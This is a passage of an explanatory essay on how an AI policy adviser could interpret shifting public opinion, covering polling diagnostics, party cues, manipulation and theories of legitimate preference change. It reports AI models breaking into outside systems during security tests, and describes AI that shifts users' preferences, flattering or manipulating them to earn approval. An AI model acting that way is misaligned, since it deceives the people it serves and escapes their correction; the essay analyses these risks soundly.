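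Tsirtsis and colleagues also simulated a real Twitter network of about 81,000 users, with invented opinions and edits modelled on Gemma's. When 60% of users let the AI edit their posts, average opinion on abortion shifted by up to 8.9 times as much as it would have from a single round of editing. Nobody has measured such amplification on a real platform. The simulation assumes that these users accept every edit. A step in the model also has no fixed length, so the full shift might take weeks or decades, and a platform may not keep its editing tool that long. LinkedIn withdrew its tool for improving posts in 2026, after more than two years.

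### The thermostatic model

Opinion also reacts to what government does. In the thermostatic model, which Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, set out and tested, people ask for more of a policy when there is less of it than they want, and stop asking once they have enough:

R = P* − P

R is the demand for more, P* is the level the public prefers and P is the current level. Suppose Eastmere charges £4 and residents would prefer £10, so demand for an increase is £6. If the council raises the charge to £10, that demand disappears. A survey on whether the charge should go up would then show a sharp fall in support, even though residents still prefer £10.

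Most surveys on public spending ask whether government spends too much or too little, so they measure R. Wlezien calculated net support for more spending by subtracting the percentage of Americans answering "too much" from the percentage answering "too little", then compared its yearly changes from 1977 to 1991 with changes in the budget. For each 1% that Congress added to defence funding after inflation, net support fell by 2.7 points. This estimate accounts for changes in how much Americans disliked the Soviet Union, which Wlezien used as a stand-in for the preferred level of defence spending. For social programmes, the fall was only 0.18 points, and people responded to total social funding rather than to the budget for each programme. People can react only to changes they hear about, and Neuner, Soroka and Wlezien find that the media help individuals react to them.

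The defence result is based on 15 yearly observations, but later work supports the general idea. In *What moves (spending) mood?*, Van Hauwaert, Wlezien and Carlin (2025) found a similar reaction to total social spending between 1976 and 2019, though not on education. At the same level of spending, net support for more spending was also about 3 points lower under Democratic presidents than under Republican ones. People may take the president's party as a sign of where policy is heading, or they may be reacting to laws that don't show up in the spending figures.

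An AI that adjusts policy to match opinion therefore changes the next reading of opinion. Wlezien notes that if policymakers overshoot the preferred level, the public will want less, and old data make overshooting easy. Suppose Eastmere's adviser sets the price each year using the previous year's survey:

new price = current price + k × (£10 − last year's price)

The number k is the share of the requested change that the adviser makes. The price has been £4 for two years, and residents want £10 throughout.

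| Share of the requested change (k) | Now | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | £4 | £10 | £16 | £16 | £10 | £4 | £4 |
| Half | £4 | £7 | £10 | £11.50 | £11.50 | £10.75 | £10 |
| A quarter | £4 | £5.50 | £7 | £8.13 | £8.88 | £9.34 | £9.63 |

In the top row, the price is correct after one year. But the adviser is still reading a survey from when it was £4, so it adds another £6. The price then swings between £4 and £16 indefinitely, and anyone watching the surveys would think residents kept changing their minds. Smaller steps prevent this but slow the response. Asking residents what price they want, rather than whether it should rise, would also prevent it.

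Real surveys are less precise than this example, because respondents answer "too little" without saying how much more they want. Their timing also matters. Wlezien explains that an earlier study missed the public's reaction to defence budgets partly because it averaged all the polls in a calendar year, mixing answers given before a decision with answers given after it. An adviser should record which policy was in force on the day of each interview.

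### American opinion on immigration

Gallup has asked Americans since 1965 whether immigration should increase, decrease or stay at its present level, and its *June Wave 1* (2026) gives the full series. The share wanting a decrease rose from 31% in 2021 to 55% in 2024, while Joe Biden was president. It then fell to 30% in June 2025, five months after Donald Trump returned to office, and was 29% in June 2026. Unauthorised border crossings had meanwhile dropped to their lowest level in decades, according to Axios' *Americans warm to immigration as Trump ramps up deportations* (2025). An adviser that treated the 55% as a lasting mandate for ever tighter limits would, within a year, have been following a view that only a minority still held.

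The 2025 fall in support for reducing immigration was real. Gallup interviewed 1,402 adults that year, far too many for chance to produce a 25-point drop. A surplus of Democrats in the sample could not explain it either, because the share of Republicans wanting a decrease also fell, from 88% in 2024 to 48% in 2026. *Fewer Americans See Immigration as Critical Threat; Two-Thirds Back Citizenship Path* (Kafura, 2026) reports that the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a research organisation, also found Americans far less likely to call immigration a critical threat.

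It is harder to say why. Gallup's *Americans' Support for Immigration Down, Still Strong* suggests that some Republicans felt the government was dealing with the problem, which is the thermostatic explanation. It also mentions the change of president and a shift in political messaging, either of which could have acted as a party cue. Support for hiring many more Border Patrol agents fell from 76% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, as expected if people thought there was now enough enforcement. But the share calling immigration a good thing for the country rose from 64% to 79% in 2025, before slipping to 73%. That question isn't about whether people want more or less of something, so a thermostatic model with fixed preferences doesn't readily explain the rise. Some people may have come to prefer more immigration, perhaps after seeing the deportations.

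### Different causes, the same curve

The uncertainty about immigration is an example of a general problem that the Friedkin–Johnsen model makes exact. If the AI that edits Eastmere's posts is replaced with a mayor who openly supports the charge, the model can give identical results. Her opinion stays at 0.80, and she receives a tenth of the attention that each resident gives to other people, so her term in the equation is (1 − λᵢ) × 0.1 × 0.80, the same as the AI's. Every resident's opinion then follows the same path as before, and even a perfect survey of the whole city at every step could not show whether the cause was an elite cue or hidden editing.

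A published report could produce nearly the same curve. Suppose it moves every resident's initial view from 0.50 to 0.557, and people gradually bring what they say into line. With a stubbornness of 0.3, average opinion would go as follows:

| Cause | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI editing, or the mayor | 0.500 | 0.521 | 0.534 | 0.543 | 0.557 |
| Published report | 0.500 | 0.517 | 0.529 | 0.537 | 0.557 |

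The two curves are never much more than 0.005 apart. If these numbers were shares of residents in favour, the gap would be half a percentage point, and a survey would need almost 40,000 respondents to have a margin of error that small. A report that reached people at a slightly different pace could close even that gap.

Other kinds of data can separate the three explanations:

| Extra data | AI editing | The mayor | The report |
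|---|---|---|---|
| Network: who listens to whom | People whose contacts use the tool move first | Her followers move first | Readers move first, then their contacts |
| Timing | The rise starts when the tool launches | It starts when she speaks | It starts on publication |
| Exposure | Published posts differ from their drafts in one direction | People who moved know her position | People who moved know the findings |
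| Individual histories once the influence stops | People drift back to their initial views | People drift back | People stay where they are |

Individual histories would also expose cohort replacement, as in any panel survey.

The network is the hardest of these to observe. *Evaluating Policy Effects through Opinion Dynamics and Network Sampling* (2025) describes two ways to estimate how much weight people give each other. Researchers can run controlled experiments that track how people adjust their beliefs in response to their peers, or fit a model to observed opinions. The second method is risky here because it relies on the ambiguous opinion curves.

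If a platform switched off the editing tool for a random half of Eastmere's users, those users would still read edited posts from the other half, so the comparison would understate the tool's effect. Switching it off for whole towns would avoid most of this problem. Drafts and exposure records belong to the platforms. The EU's Digital Services Act obliges the largest platforms to give approved researchers access to data for studying systemic risks, but Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that courts would count biased editing as such a risk.

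### How well the models fit real opinion

A model can match past data without being right. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of work in statistical physics and related fields, distinguishes calibration (estimating a model's parameters from data) from validation (testing its predictions). It argues that a model's assumptions and predictions both need empirical support before anyone bases policy on the model.

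The Friedkin–Johnsen model has done reasonably well in small settings. Tsirtsis and colleagues cite tests in small groups, book clubs and the negotiations for the 2015 Paris climate agreement. In such settings, researchers can often find out who took part and what they thought at the start, but nobody has that information for a city.

Moor-Smith and Carpentras (2026), in *Testing the validity of multiple opinion dynamics models*, put four other models through a harder test. They used the European Social Survey, a repeated cross-section, and chose six questions on which opinion had moved a good deal, including British attitudes to immigration and Finnish satisfaction with democracy. They calibrated each model on the earlier surveys and then had it predict each later survey from the one before. The score compares the model's errors with those of a forecast that nothing will change:

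score = 1 − (model's error ÷ error of the "no change" forecast)

A model scores 1 if its predictions are perfect and 0 if they are no better than a forecast of no change. All four models scored around 0, and none consistently beat the no-change forecast. For most of them, calibration had chosen parameters that effectively stopped people from influencing each other, because the models were most accurate when they predicted no change.

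The procedure itself seems sound. When Moor-Smith and Carpentras generated artificial opinions from a model, they could usually recover its behaviour, provided opinions moved enough and the model was not too random. Even then, different parameter values could produce the same movements, so a good fit would not have shown how stubborn or open-minded people were. The test may also require predictions these models cannot make, because they predict the next survey from the current spread of opinion alone and so cannot account in advance for a war, a scandal or a new law. The Friedkin–Johnsen model was not among the four tested, so how well it predicts national surveys remains an open question.

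The thermostatic model includes outside events and fits the data better. In the study by Van Hauwaert and colleagues, national income, total social spending and the president's party together accounted for about half of the movement over time in Americans' spending preferences. That figure measures fit to the data used to estimate the model, which is an easier test than predicting new data. The study used national income as a stand-in for the preferred level of spending, but income and social spending rose almost together (correlation 0.95), so the estimates depend on the few years in which they diverged.

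Eastmere's adviser can hold any model it uses to the standard that Moor-Smith and Carpentras set. Before each survey, the adviser should write down the model's prediction next to the forecast that support will not change. If the model is no more accurate than that forecast over several surveys, the adviser has no reason to trust the model's estimates of the effect of a speech or an editing tool.

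## A worked diagnosis: American opinion on AI in 2026

American opinion on AI in 2026 shows how well the same diagnostic steps, in the same order, work on real polls, which are messier than the figures for fictional Eastmere. In October, 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI, up six points from December 2025, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). YouGov titled its report on a September poll *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). An AI adviser to Congress that read only these two reports might conclude that the public had turned against AI during the year and now wanted a law.

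### Levels and trends

Most Americans were worried about AI by late September. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast in a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), the public wanted to slow AI down but not stop it. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, cites a poll for the news site Politico in which about two thirds saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity.

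These figures describe a level, and are evidence of a rise only if the same pollster asked the same question earlier. In May, YouGov (2026) found 71% saying that AI was moving too fast, seven points above the 64% from September. Differences in recruitment could easily produce that gap, because YouGov uses an opt-in panel and AP-NORC recruits its panel at random. The two polls are therefore weak evidence that Americans calmed down over a summer of alarming news.

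Two polls on regulation, taken weeks apart, differ by even more. In early June, 45% of registered voters told a poll for the news service The Center Square that there was too little government regulation of AI. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) reports that 68% of adult citizens said the government had done too little, in a University of Pennsylvania survey that began on June 16. About 19% of the first group chose none of the three main answers, compared with 2% of the second, so part of the gap may depend on how easy it was to say "not sure". The options offered matter too. In September, 48% of Politico's respondents wanted a pause in AI development, but only 30% of Quinnipiac's wanted companies to stop until someone could evaluate the safety of their systems. Quinnipiac also offered the option of slowing down,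 which 47% chose.

The adviser should therefore look for trends only within a single pollster's series. Two more useful series are Gallup's yearly survey with Bentley University, reported in *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), and a question Pew Research Center has asked since 2021, reported in McClain and Park's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

| Source | Answer | Earlier | Later |
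|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator Research | AI needs more regulation | 60% (December 2025) | 66% (October 2026) |
| Navigator Research | AI is among the top five issues | 7% (December 2025) | 21% (October 2026) |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Government has done too little to regulate AI | Statistically the same (February–March 2026) | 68% (June–July 2026) |
| McClain and Park | More concerned than excited about AI | 50% (2025) | 52% (June 2026) |
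| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | AI will do more harm than good in daily life | About the same (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |

"Concerns are rising quickly" is true of only some of these questions. Even Gallup's eight-point rise only brought the figure back to about its 2023 level of 40%. In Pew's series, concern jumped from 38% to 52% between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT spread, and has hardly changed since. The clearest change in 2026 is that three times as many people now rank AI among the country's most important issues.

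### Whether the six points are real

The claim that more Americans want regulation than a year ago rests on Navigator alone. E&E News' *Most Americans know little about data centers, poll finds* calls it a Democratic-aligned firm that focuses on message testing, or finding out which arguments work. *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025) gives an example from the December poll, in which two replies to the same case for building data centers differed by 40 points in net support. One reply promised to protect consumers, and the other promised to slow or stop construction.

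A firm that knows this much about wording could write a question to get a high figure. The December report describes the most popular answer as more regulation "to limit its potential negative impact on society", a phrase that gives people a reason to agree. But if the wording was the same in October, it can't explain the six-point change.

Chance is harder to rule out as the cause of the six-point rise. Russell and colleagues' Navigator survey reached 1,000 registered voters. If the October survey was the same size, the margin of error on the change is 4.2 points before allowing for weighting. Weighting widens the margin by about 30% in Annenberg's survey and 37% in AP-NORC's. The same increases would bring Navigator's margin to 5.5 or 5.8 points, so the rise would be only just outside it.

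Too many Democrats in the October sample, a common cause of false swings in polls, could not have produced the rise. In December, 63% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans wanted more regulation, so even a sample made up entirely of December's Democrats would have reached only 63%. Fake respondents are less likely than in most opt-in polls, because Navigator's contractor checked the December respondents against a voter file. The adviser can't rule out that, after weeks of news about AI, people in both parties who worried about it had become more willing to answer surveys by October.

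The rise is therefore probably real but small, and the evidence for it depends on one firm's polling. Data from a second pollster that asked about regulation in the same words before and after September would do more to confirm or refute the rise than further analysis of Navigator's data.

### How much turnover could have added

An American who lives to about 79 is an adult for about 61 years. If the population stayed the same size and shape, about one adult in 61, or 1.6%, would be replaced each year. If support for more regulation were 20 points higher among new adults than among those who died, turnover would raise overall support by about 0.3 points a year, and by less in the ten months between Navigator's two polls. Even if every new adult wanted more regulation and none of the people who died had, turnover would have raised support by only about 1.4 points between the polls, because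 about 1.4% of adults were replaced in that time.

Young people entering the population may well have been slightly lowering the demand for AI regulation, if views on regulation follow the same pattern as concern about AI. In June 2026, according to McClain and Park, 55% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 59% of those aged 65 and over. Two years earlier, the figures were 39% and 59%.

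The same figures show that many young adults changed their minds. Concern among under-30s rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026. Some people turn 30 each year and others turn 18, but only about a quarter of the group changes in three years. For turnover to explain all 13 points, concern would have had to be 52 points higher among the newcomers than among those who left. Over the same period, concern among people aged 50 to 64 fell from 59% to 47%. The national figure has been flat since 2023, so it doesn't show these opposite movements.

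Cohort replacement can't explain much of the six-point shift. One doubt remains because Navigator's December poll covered registered voters, and registration can change faster than the population, especially before a midterm election. But with a 20-point gap, three in ten registered voters would have to be new since December to produce the shift. The registration rolls could confirm that no change that large happened.

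### News about AI from July to September

Between July 30 and September 9, the AI company Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. In the second week of September, one of its researchers resigned and accused the company of "gambling with our lives", as Landymore reports. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay asking the leading American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed it.

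The timing is consistent with these events having mattered. Annenberg finished interviewing on July 19, eleven days before the first disclosure, and had found no change in demand for regulation since the spring. Its survey could pick up change, since it found that opposition to new data centers in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61% over the same months. If Navigator's respondents were equally steady until July, most of their six-point rise came later. That assumption is very uncertain, because the two pollsters asked different questions and Annenberg could have missed a rise of three or four points.

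Navigator's question about priorities gives firmer dates. The share naming AI among the top five issues for the president and Congress rose from 7% in December to 11% in August, then to 16% in September and 21% in October. It therefore rose four points in the first eight months and ten in the next two. A worsening national mood doesn't explain the acceleration, because AP-NORC (2026) found 26% of adults saying the country was heading in the right direction in both July and September.

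The news more likely made people think about AI than changed what they thought of it. Answers to Quinnipiac's question about daily life barely changed between March and the end of September. This is weak evidence against learning, since a person can find a chatbot useful at work and still have learned that AI agents are hard to control. The favourability figures are harder to reconcile with learning. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reports that the share of people who viewed AI favourably fell from 49% in December to 42% in September, then rose to 46% in October. If people had concluded that AI was more dangerous than they'd thought, it is odd that their opinion of it began to recover within a month. Finnish support for NATO also slipped back after 2014 once attention faded.

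Besides news of rogue models, the public had possible job losses to worry about. The share of Americans expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% by June 2026 in Pew's surveys, and from 73% to 79% in a year in Gallup's. When Navigator asked people in October to pick their two main concerns about AI, 44% chose safety and security, and 35% chose the economy. Someone who lost a job offer to a machine in the spring could have wanted more regulation without having heard about Anthropic's tests.

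New information is a probable cause of the rise in attention and a plausible cause of the rise in demand for regulation. Interviews with the same people before and after September could strengthen or refute the second claim. Annenberg may be well placed to provide them. It was able to compare people's earlier use of AI with their later views on data centers, so it evidently interviewed at least some people twice. It could ask them which incidents they had heard of. If demand for regulation rose as much among those who had heard of none as among everyone else, the incidents were not the reason.

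### Party cues

Party gaps in the September polls were large. YouGov found that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. In AP-NORC's poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, a gap of 22 points with a margin of error of about 6. One possible explanation is Donald Trump, who has resisted calls to slow down because he fears that China would gain an advantage, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

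But Democrats and Republicans might differ because they have different jobs, different views of regulation in general or different opinions of whoever is in charge. Annenberg found a 22-point gap on regulation in June and July, before any of September's warnings. Its question asked whether the government had done too little, which under a Republican president invites Democrats to criticise him. To test for a cue, the adviser needs to know how each party's voters changed:

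| Want more regulation of AI | December 2025 | October 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 63% | 74% | +11 |
| Independents | 52% | 56% | +4 |
| Republicans | 59% | 61% | +2 |

Most of the shift was among Democrats, and the gap between the parties grew from 4 points to 13. That 9-point widening could be chance, because with about 400 voters from each party in each survey, its margin of error is slightly over 9 points. Another series shows a similar divergence over a longer period. In 2023, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI might cause the end of humanity. By September 2026, 61% of liberals were, and 44% of conservatives. Liberals rose 19 points while conservatives barely changed, which is far too large a difference to dismiss as noise, though it could have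 happened at any time in those three years.

A widening partisan gap is one sign of a cue, but at least three explanations fit this one. The news may have pushed everyone towards regulation while Trump's opposition to it held Republicans back. Democrats may have moved towards regulation because Trump opposed it, as Danish left-wing voters moved against cutting early retirement when the prime minister proposed it. Or the response may be thermostatic, with Democrats wanting more oversight because Trump's stance led them to expect less than before.

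Trump's AI summit with technology companies looks like a clearer test. He argued there that the companies should regulate themselves, and signed an executive order renaming AI "Super Intelligence". Republicans' net favourability towards AI, the share with a favourable view minus the share with an unfavourable one, had fallen from +17 in December to −1 in September. After the summit it was back at +15. If pollsters adopt the new name, their results will no longer be comparable with earlier ones.

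The rest of the sample weakens the case that Republicans were following their leader. Net favourability among all respondents rose 10 points in the same month. If Republicans made up 40% of the sample, everyone else must have risen by about 6 points. Republicans therefore rose about 10 points more than everyone else, but the margin of error on that difference is around 17. Also, 59% of Americans had heard little or nothing about the summit. If the same was true of Republicans, those who had heard more would have needed to move by 39 net points to account for the whole rebound. Older men of all parties recovered by 22 points, more than Republicans did.

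Voters also had unusually little partisan guidance. In October, 44% trusted neither party on AI or were unsure, compared with 20% on immigration. Most people were unfamiliar with two of the leaders calling for a slowdown, Amodei (83%) and Altman (65%). Musk was well known and had a net favourability of +31 among Republicans, but he had endorsed the slowdown and Trump opposed it, so Republicans who trusted both men received conflicting cues.

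Party cues may have widened the gap, but the evidence that they caused the overall rise is weak. Monthly figures by party would help test both claims, especially if the adviser compared them with a dated list of Democratic leaders' statements. A jump among Democrats within days of a prominent Democrat's call for regulation would be substantial evidence for party cues. So would an experiment in which a random half of Republicans were told where Trump stands, if their answers moved toward his position. The evidence would be stronger still if Trump later backed regulation and Republicans followed while the news stayed the same.

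### Manipulation

Industry, advocacy groups and foreign governments all have reasons to influence what Americans think about AI. Opinion polls can hardly show whether such influence caused a shift in opinion, so the adviser has to start with the campaigns and ask who paid for them, whether the funding was concealed, what they claimed and how many people they reached.

In Politico's poll, 26% thought AI leaders were warning of extinction as a marketing stunt, and Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the heads of AI companies. If those leaders were knowingly exaggerating the danger to make their products seem powerful, their warnings would be manipulation under the definition used here. Amodei put his name to his essay and his business was publicly known, so nobody concealed the source. The security incidents are part of the evidence on whether he overstated the risk. Examining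 the records of what the models did is a better way for an adviser to judge this than guessing at an executive's motives.

The number of voters a hidden campaign could reach limits how much of the rise it can explain. The campaign video that Chen and colleagues tested raised support for a policy by 13.5 points. A deceptive video with the same effect would have had to reach 44% of voters just before the October poll to raise demand for regulation by six points. If only a third of the effect remained at the time of the interviews, the video could not have produced the rise even if every voter had seen it once. A long campaign that repeated its message might have a larger effect, but it would also leave more traces in advertising records and platform data.

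The diagnosis should therefore leave manipulation as an open question rather than call it unlikely. The diagnosis would change if a platform reported that a network of fake accounts had spread false stories about AI to tens of millions of Americans over the summer, or if spending records linked such stories to a hidden sponsor.

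## Theories of which changes in preference should count

Even a perfect diagnosis would not tell Eastmere's AI adviser which preferences to follow. Suppose a sound new survey finds 53% of residents in favour of the road charge, up from 40%, and the adviser somehow knows where all 13 points came from. Cohort replacement contributed 3 points, the air-quality measurements 3, the mayor's endorsement 3 and the camera firm's invented figures about child deaths 4. If the adviser cancels the changes it refuses to count, support comes out as follows:

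| Which changes count | Support for the charge |
|---|---|
| All of them | 53% |
| All except those the firm's deception caused | 49% |
| Only cohort replacement and new information | 46% |
| None | 40% |

A majority supports the charge only in the top row. More polling can't settle which row is right, because the disagreement is about what a government owes its citizens.

### Counting every current preference equally

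As Ahrens (2024) recalls in *The impact of public opinion on voting and policymaking*, the political scientist Robert Dahl held that a democracy should keep responding to its citizens' preferences, "considered as political equals". On the simplest reading, that means responding to the 53%. One resident may support the charge after studying the measurements and another because the mayor does, but their preferences count equally, just as votes do regardless of voters' reasons.

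AI researchers have a more mathematical argument for adding up preferences, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) set out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* before criticising it. It comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose a number, called a utility, can represent how much each person wants each outcome, and that the AI's own choices are consistent in the same way. Suppose also that whenever everyone prefers one outcome to another, the AI does too. Harsanyi proved that the AI must then rank outcomes by a weighted sum:

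U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Uᵢ(x) is person i's utility from outcome x, and wᵢ is that person's weight. The theorem does not determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal, because someone who did not know which person they would be should consider themselves equally likely to be anyone.

The formula doesn't depend on how people formed their preferences, so changes from all four causes count in full. However, the proof also requires everyone to hold the same factual beliefs, which they don't when a firm has misled some of them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that anyone can put different people's utilities on one scale without a further moral argument.

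Under equal counting, the adviser only has to check that the answers come from real residents. It can still remove forged comments, since they don't represent any citizen. Equal counting would be a bigger change than it sounds, because Ahrens reports that in both the United States and Europe, policy matches the preferences of richer and better-educated citizens more closely than those of other people.

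### Filtering preferences

Adding up satisfactions means counting a sadist's pleasure alongside a starving person's relief at being fed, a problem Goodin (1995) takes up in *Laundering preferences*. The usual remedy is to give people rights that protect them from others' cruelty, but Goodin thinks this gives up on preferences too soon. A person's preferences include more than a ranking of outcomes, and a government can respond to some of them and disregard others. In Eastmere, one supporter of the charge may want cleaner air, while another wants to keep poorer people from the next town out of the centre. An adviser that launders preferences would count the wish for cleaner air but not the wish for exclusion.

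Goodin's practical proposal is mild. Legislators could still vote as their constituents wished, but the rules of debate would stop them from insulting groups of citizens in the chamber. He cares mainly about protecting people's self-respect. He filters preferences by motive, which is a poor defence against manipulation. If a mother backs the charge because the firm's figures frightened her, his filter would still count her preference, because her motive is excellent even though her belief is false.

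The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is more concerned with the conditions in which preferences form. People often stop wanting what they have no chance of getting, and philosophers call the result an adaptive preference. If Eastmere's poorest districts have had no buses for thirty years, people there may say in a survey that they don't want the revenue from the charge spent on buses. Sunstein argues that a government should not take such an answer as given, because unjust conditions helped produce it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, drawing on the philosophers Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, add that preferences which have adapted to oppressive conditions are no better informed than the ones they replaced. Giving people more facts won't necessarily restore their earlier preferences.

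Sunstein's argument applies to steady opinion as much as to shifts. The 40% in the earlier survey may have reflected decades of poor transport. If so, an adviser that treated it as the natural level of support would be protecting the effects of that neglect.

James Fishkin, a political scientist, asks what people would think if they had a good chance to consider an issue. In his deliberative polls, organisers interview a random sample, give participants balanced briefing material, and bring them together to discuss it in small groups and question competing experts. They then interview the participants again. In Eastmere, a statistician from the other side would probably discredit the firm's figures within an hour, and the mayor's name would matter less once people had read her plan.

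Fishkin's method has the advantage that nobody has to rule on an individual's motives or upbringing, because the participants do their own filtering. But somebody has to choose the experts and decide what "balanced" means, and residents who did not attend may see no reason to accept the result. An AI could skip the meeting by inferring what people would want if they were better informed, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe as a partial solution. This would be cheaper but riskier, because residents may never learn what the AI has inferred on their behalf and so may be unable to correct it, as participants in a deliberative poll can when the organisers misunderstand them.

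### No untouched baseline

The political theorist Lisa Disch argues that leaders who claim to speak for a group help to create the group and its demands. This challenges the idea, implied by all these filters, that a truer preference lies beneath the one people express. Before the mayor's campaign, Eastmere may have had no clean-air voters, only parents who felt vaguely uneasy about traffic. If so, removing the mayor's 3 points would give an estimate of what residents would say if they had heard from other leaders instead, not what they had wanted all along.

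Ahrens's review compares two bodies of research on how people form political preferences. Many political economists treat opinion as independent of politics, with people working out what they want from their income, job and social position and then voting for it. Research in political psychology finds that few people have definite views on particular policies. People do have core beliefs, such as a commitment to equality or an attachment to a party, which form mostly in youth, and they rely on leaders to connect those beliefs to policies. In one experiment that Ahrens describes, American legislators sent constituents letters stating policy positions, which the researchers varied at random. Constituents moved towards the position in the letter even when the letter gave little justification for it.

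The evidence that parties lead opinion is strong, but Ahrens also finds that people who know an issue well, or whose interests or core beliefs conflict with their party's position, tend to keep their own view. He concludes that public opinion is an "elastic corridor". Parties can move within it and occasionally stretch it, but they lose votes if they stray outside. The corridor is narrower when an issue is prominent and simple. Drivers know what £10 a day would cost them, so Eastmere's mayor probably has less room on the road charge than on the rules for the city's pension fund. This is only the outline of a theory, and Ahrens offers no way to measure how wide the corridor is.

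Disch's claim therefore holds up well for opinions on particular policies and less well for core beliefs. Core beliefs are also shaped by outside influences, usually family and class, but a mayor can't change them with a speech. An adviser that wants some check on a leader's influence could ask whether a new majority's view fits what residents have long believed about fairness or the role of government.

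If no preference is free of influence, manipulation can't mean pushing people away from what they would have wanted if left alone. The definition can still include deceiving people, because the figures on child deaths are false whatever residents wanted before they read them. The part about bypassing people's judgment is harder to keep, because following a trusted leader also saves people from judging for themselves. Ahrens gives two reasons why people follow a leader's cues. A cue simplifies a complicated world, which can be a sensible use of limited time. For a committed partisan, rejecting the party's view can also feel like rejecting part of oneself. Following a leader for that second reason is harder to describe as judgment, although the leader has deceived nobody.

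Disch would judge a system of representation by how well it allows people to contest the claims that leaders make in their name. A mayor who argues for the charge under her own name and debates her opponents meets this standard, but a firm that hides behind an invented residents' group does not, since people can't challenge a speaker they don't know about. Manipulation can then be defined as influence that prevents people from discovering or answering it, which doesn't require a baseline of preferences that nobody has influenced.

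### AI that changes the preferences it serves

An adviser that talks to residents also influences their preferences, so it is unclear which version of those preferences it should try to satisfy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that every obvious answer can lead to bad outcomes. The paper models a person as having a cognitive state, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change this state, and a person in a different state scores the same action differently.

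In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob scores the first exposure at −100. It turns him into a believer, and he scores each later exposure at +100. If leaving him alone scores zero, the AI's best choice over three rounds depends on whose scores it uses:

| Whose scores the AI uses | Three rounds of exposure | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the time of each round | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 | Expose him |
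| Bob's at the end | 100 + 100 + 100 = +300 | Expose him |
| Bob's at the start, before he believes | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | Leave him alone |
| Bob's at the start, if he already believes | 100 + 100 + 100 = +300 | Keep exposing him |

**Present preferences** fail as a standard because a system can accept one bad round to shift people's preferences, then do well by the new preferences in many later rounds. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over a long period have this incentive. Looking only one step ahead removes it in Bob's case but creates other incentives, such as using clickbait to get an immediate click even though it later erodes trust.

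**Future preferences** are worse, because the AI gains from exposing Bob even if there is only one round. Carroll and colleagues compare this with the standard way of training chatbots, in which people rate answers after reading them. A chatbot can earn a good rating by flattering the reader or leaving something out. One of Goodin's arguments has the same weakness. He thought politicians could sometimes override people's mistaken wishes if people would later be grateful, because voters could punish politicians who got it wrong. But an AI that can shape opinion could cause people to feel grateful even when it was wrong.

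Serving Bob's **initial preferences** protects him only if those preferences are worth keeping. If he already holds the belief at the start, the AI keeps him believing it, and draws him back if he recovers. An AI that serves initial preferences may also change them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and an AI that serves this ambition turns him into a poet who hates being one. For a city, serving initial preferences would also mean following the preferences of residents who have since died.

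If the council rewarded Eastmere's adviser according to how many residents approve of its recommendations a year later, the adviser could earn the reward by recommending better policies or by writing summaries that make its existing recommendations popular. Carroll and colleagues think their model could extend to the combined preferences of a group, but their worked examples all concern one person.

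They compare eight objectives and find none that avoids both harmful influence and paralysis. The most cautious objective lets an AI act only if every version of the person would consider the result at least as good as doing nothing. Bob's two selves disagree completely, so the AI could never show him anything. In Eastmere, the adviser could recommend only policies acceptable to residents both before and after they changed their minds, which would exclude many contested ones.

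Carroll and colleagues also point out that influence that seems desirable can produce the same scores. If a coach persuaded a man who dreaded his first run to start, and the man came to love running, his scores would be exactly the same as Bob's. To distinguish the coach's influence from that of the conspiracy theories, a rule must also take into account how the change came about.

### Limits on influence

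Nora Ammann offers a test of this kind in *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*. A change in someone's values is illegitimate if they could not direct it or correct its course, or were seriously hindered from doing so. She compares a man who learns to love jazz by going to concerts, because he suspects he is missing something, with a woman who learns to love it in a cult that uses drugs and coercion. Both end up with the same taste, so the difference in legitimacy must lie in how they acquired it.

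The table applies her test and the earlier theories to the four causes.

| Theory | New information | Cohort replacement | Elite cue | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal counting | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Goodin | Counts if the motive is decent | Counts if the motive is decent | Counts if the motive is decent | Counts if the victim's motive is decent |
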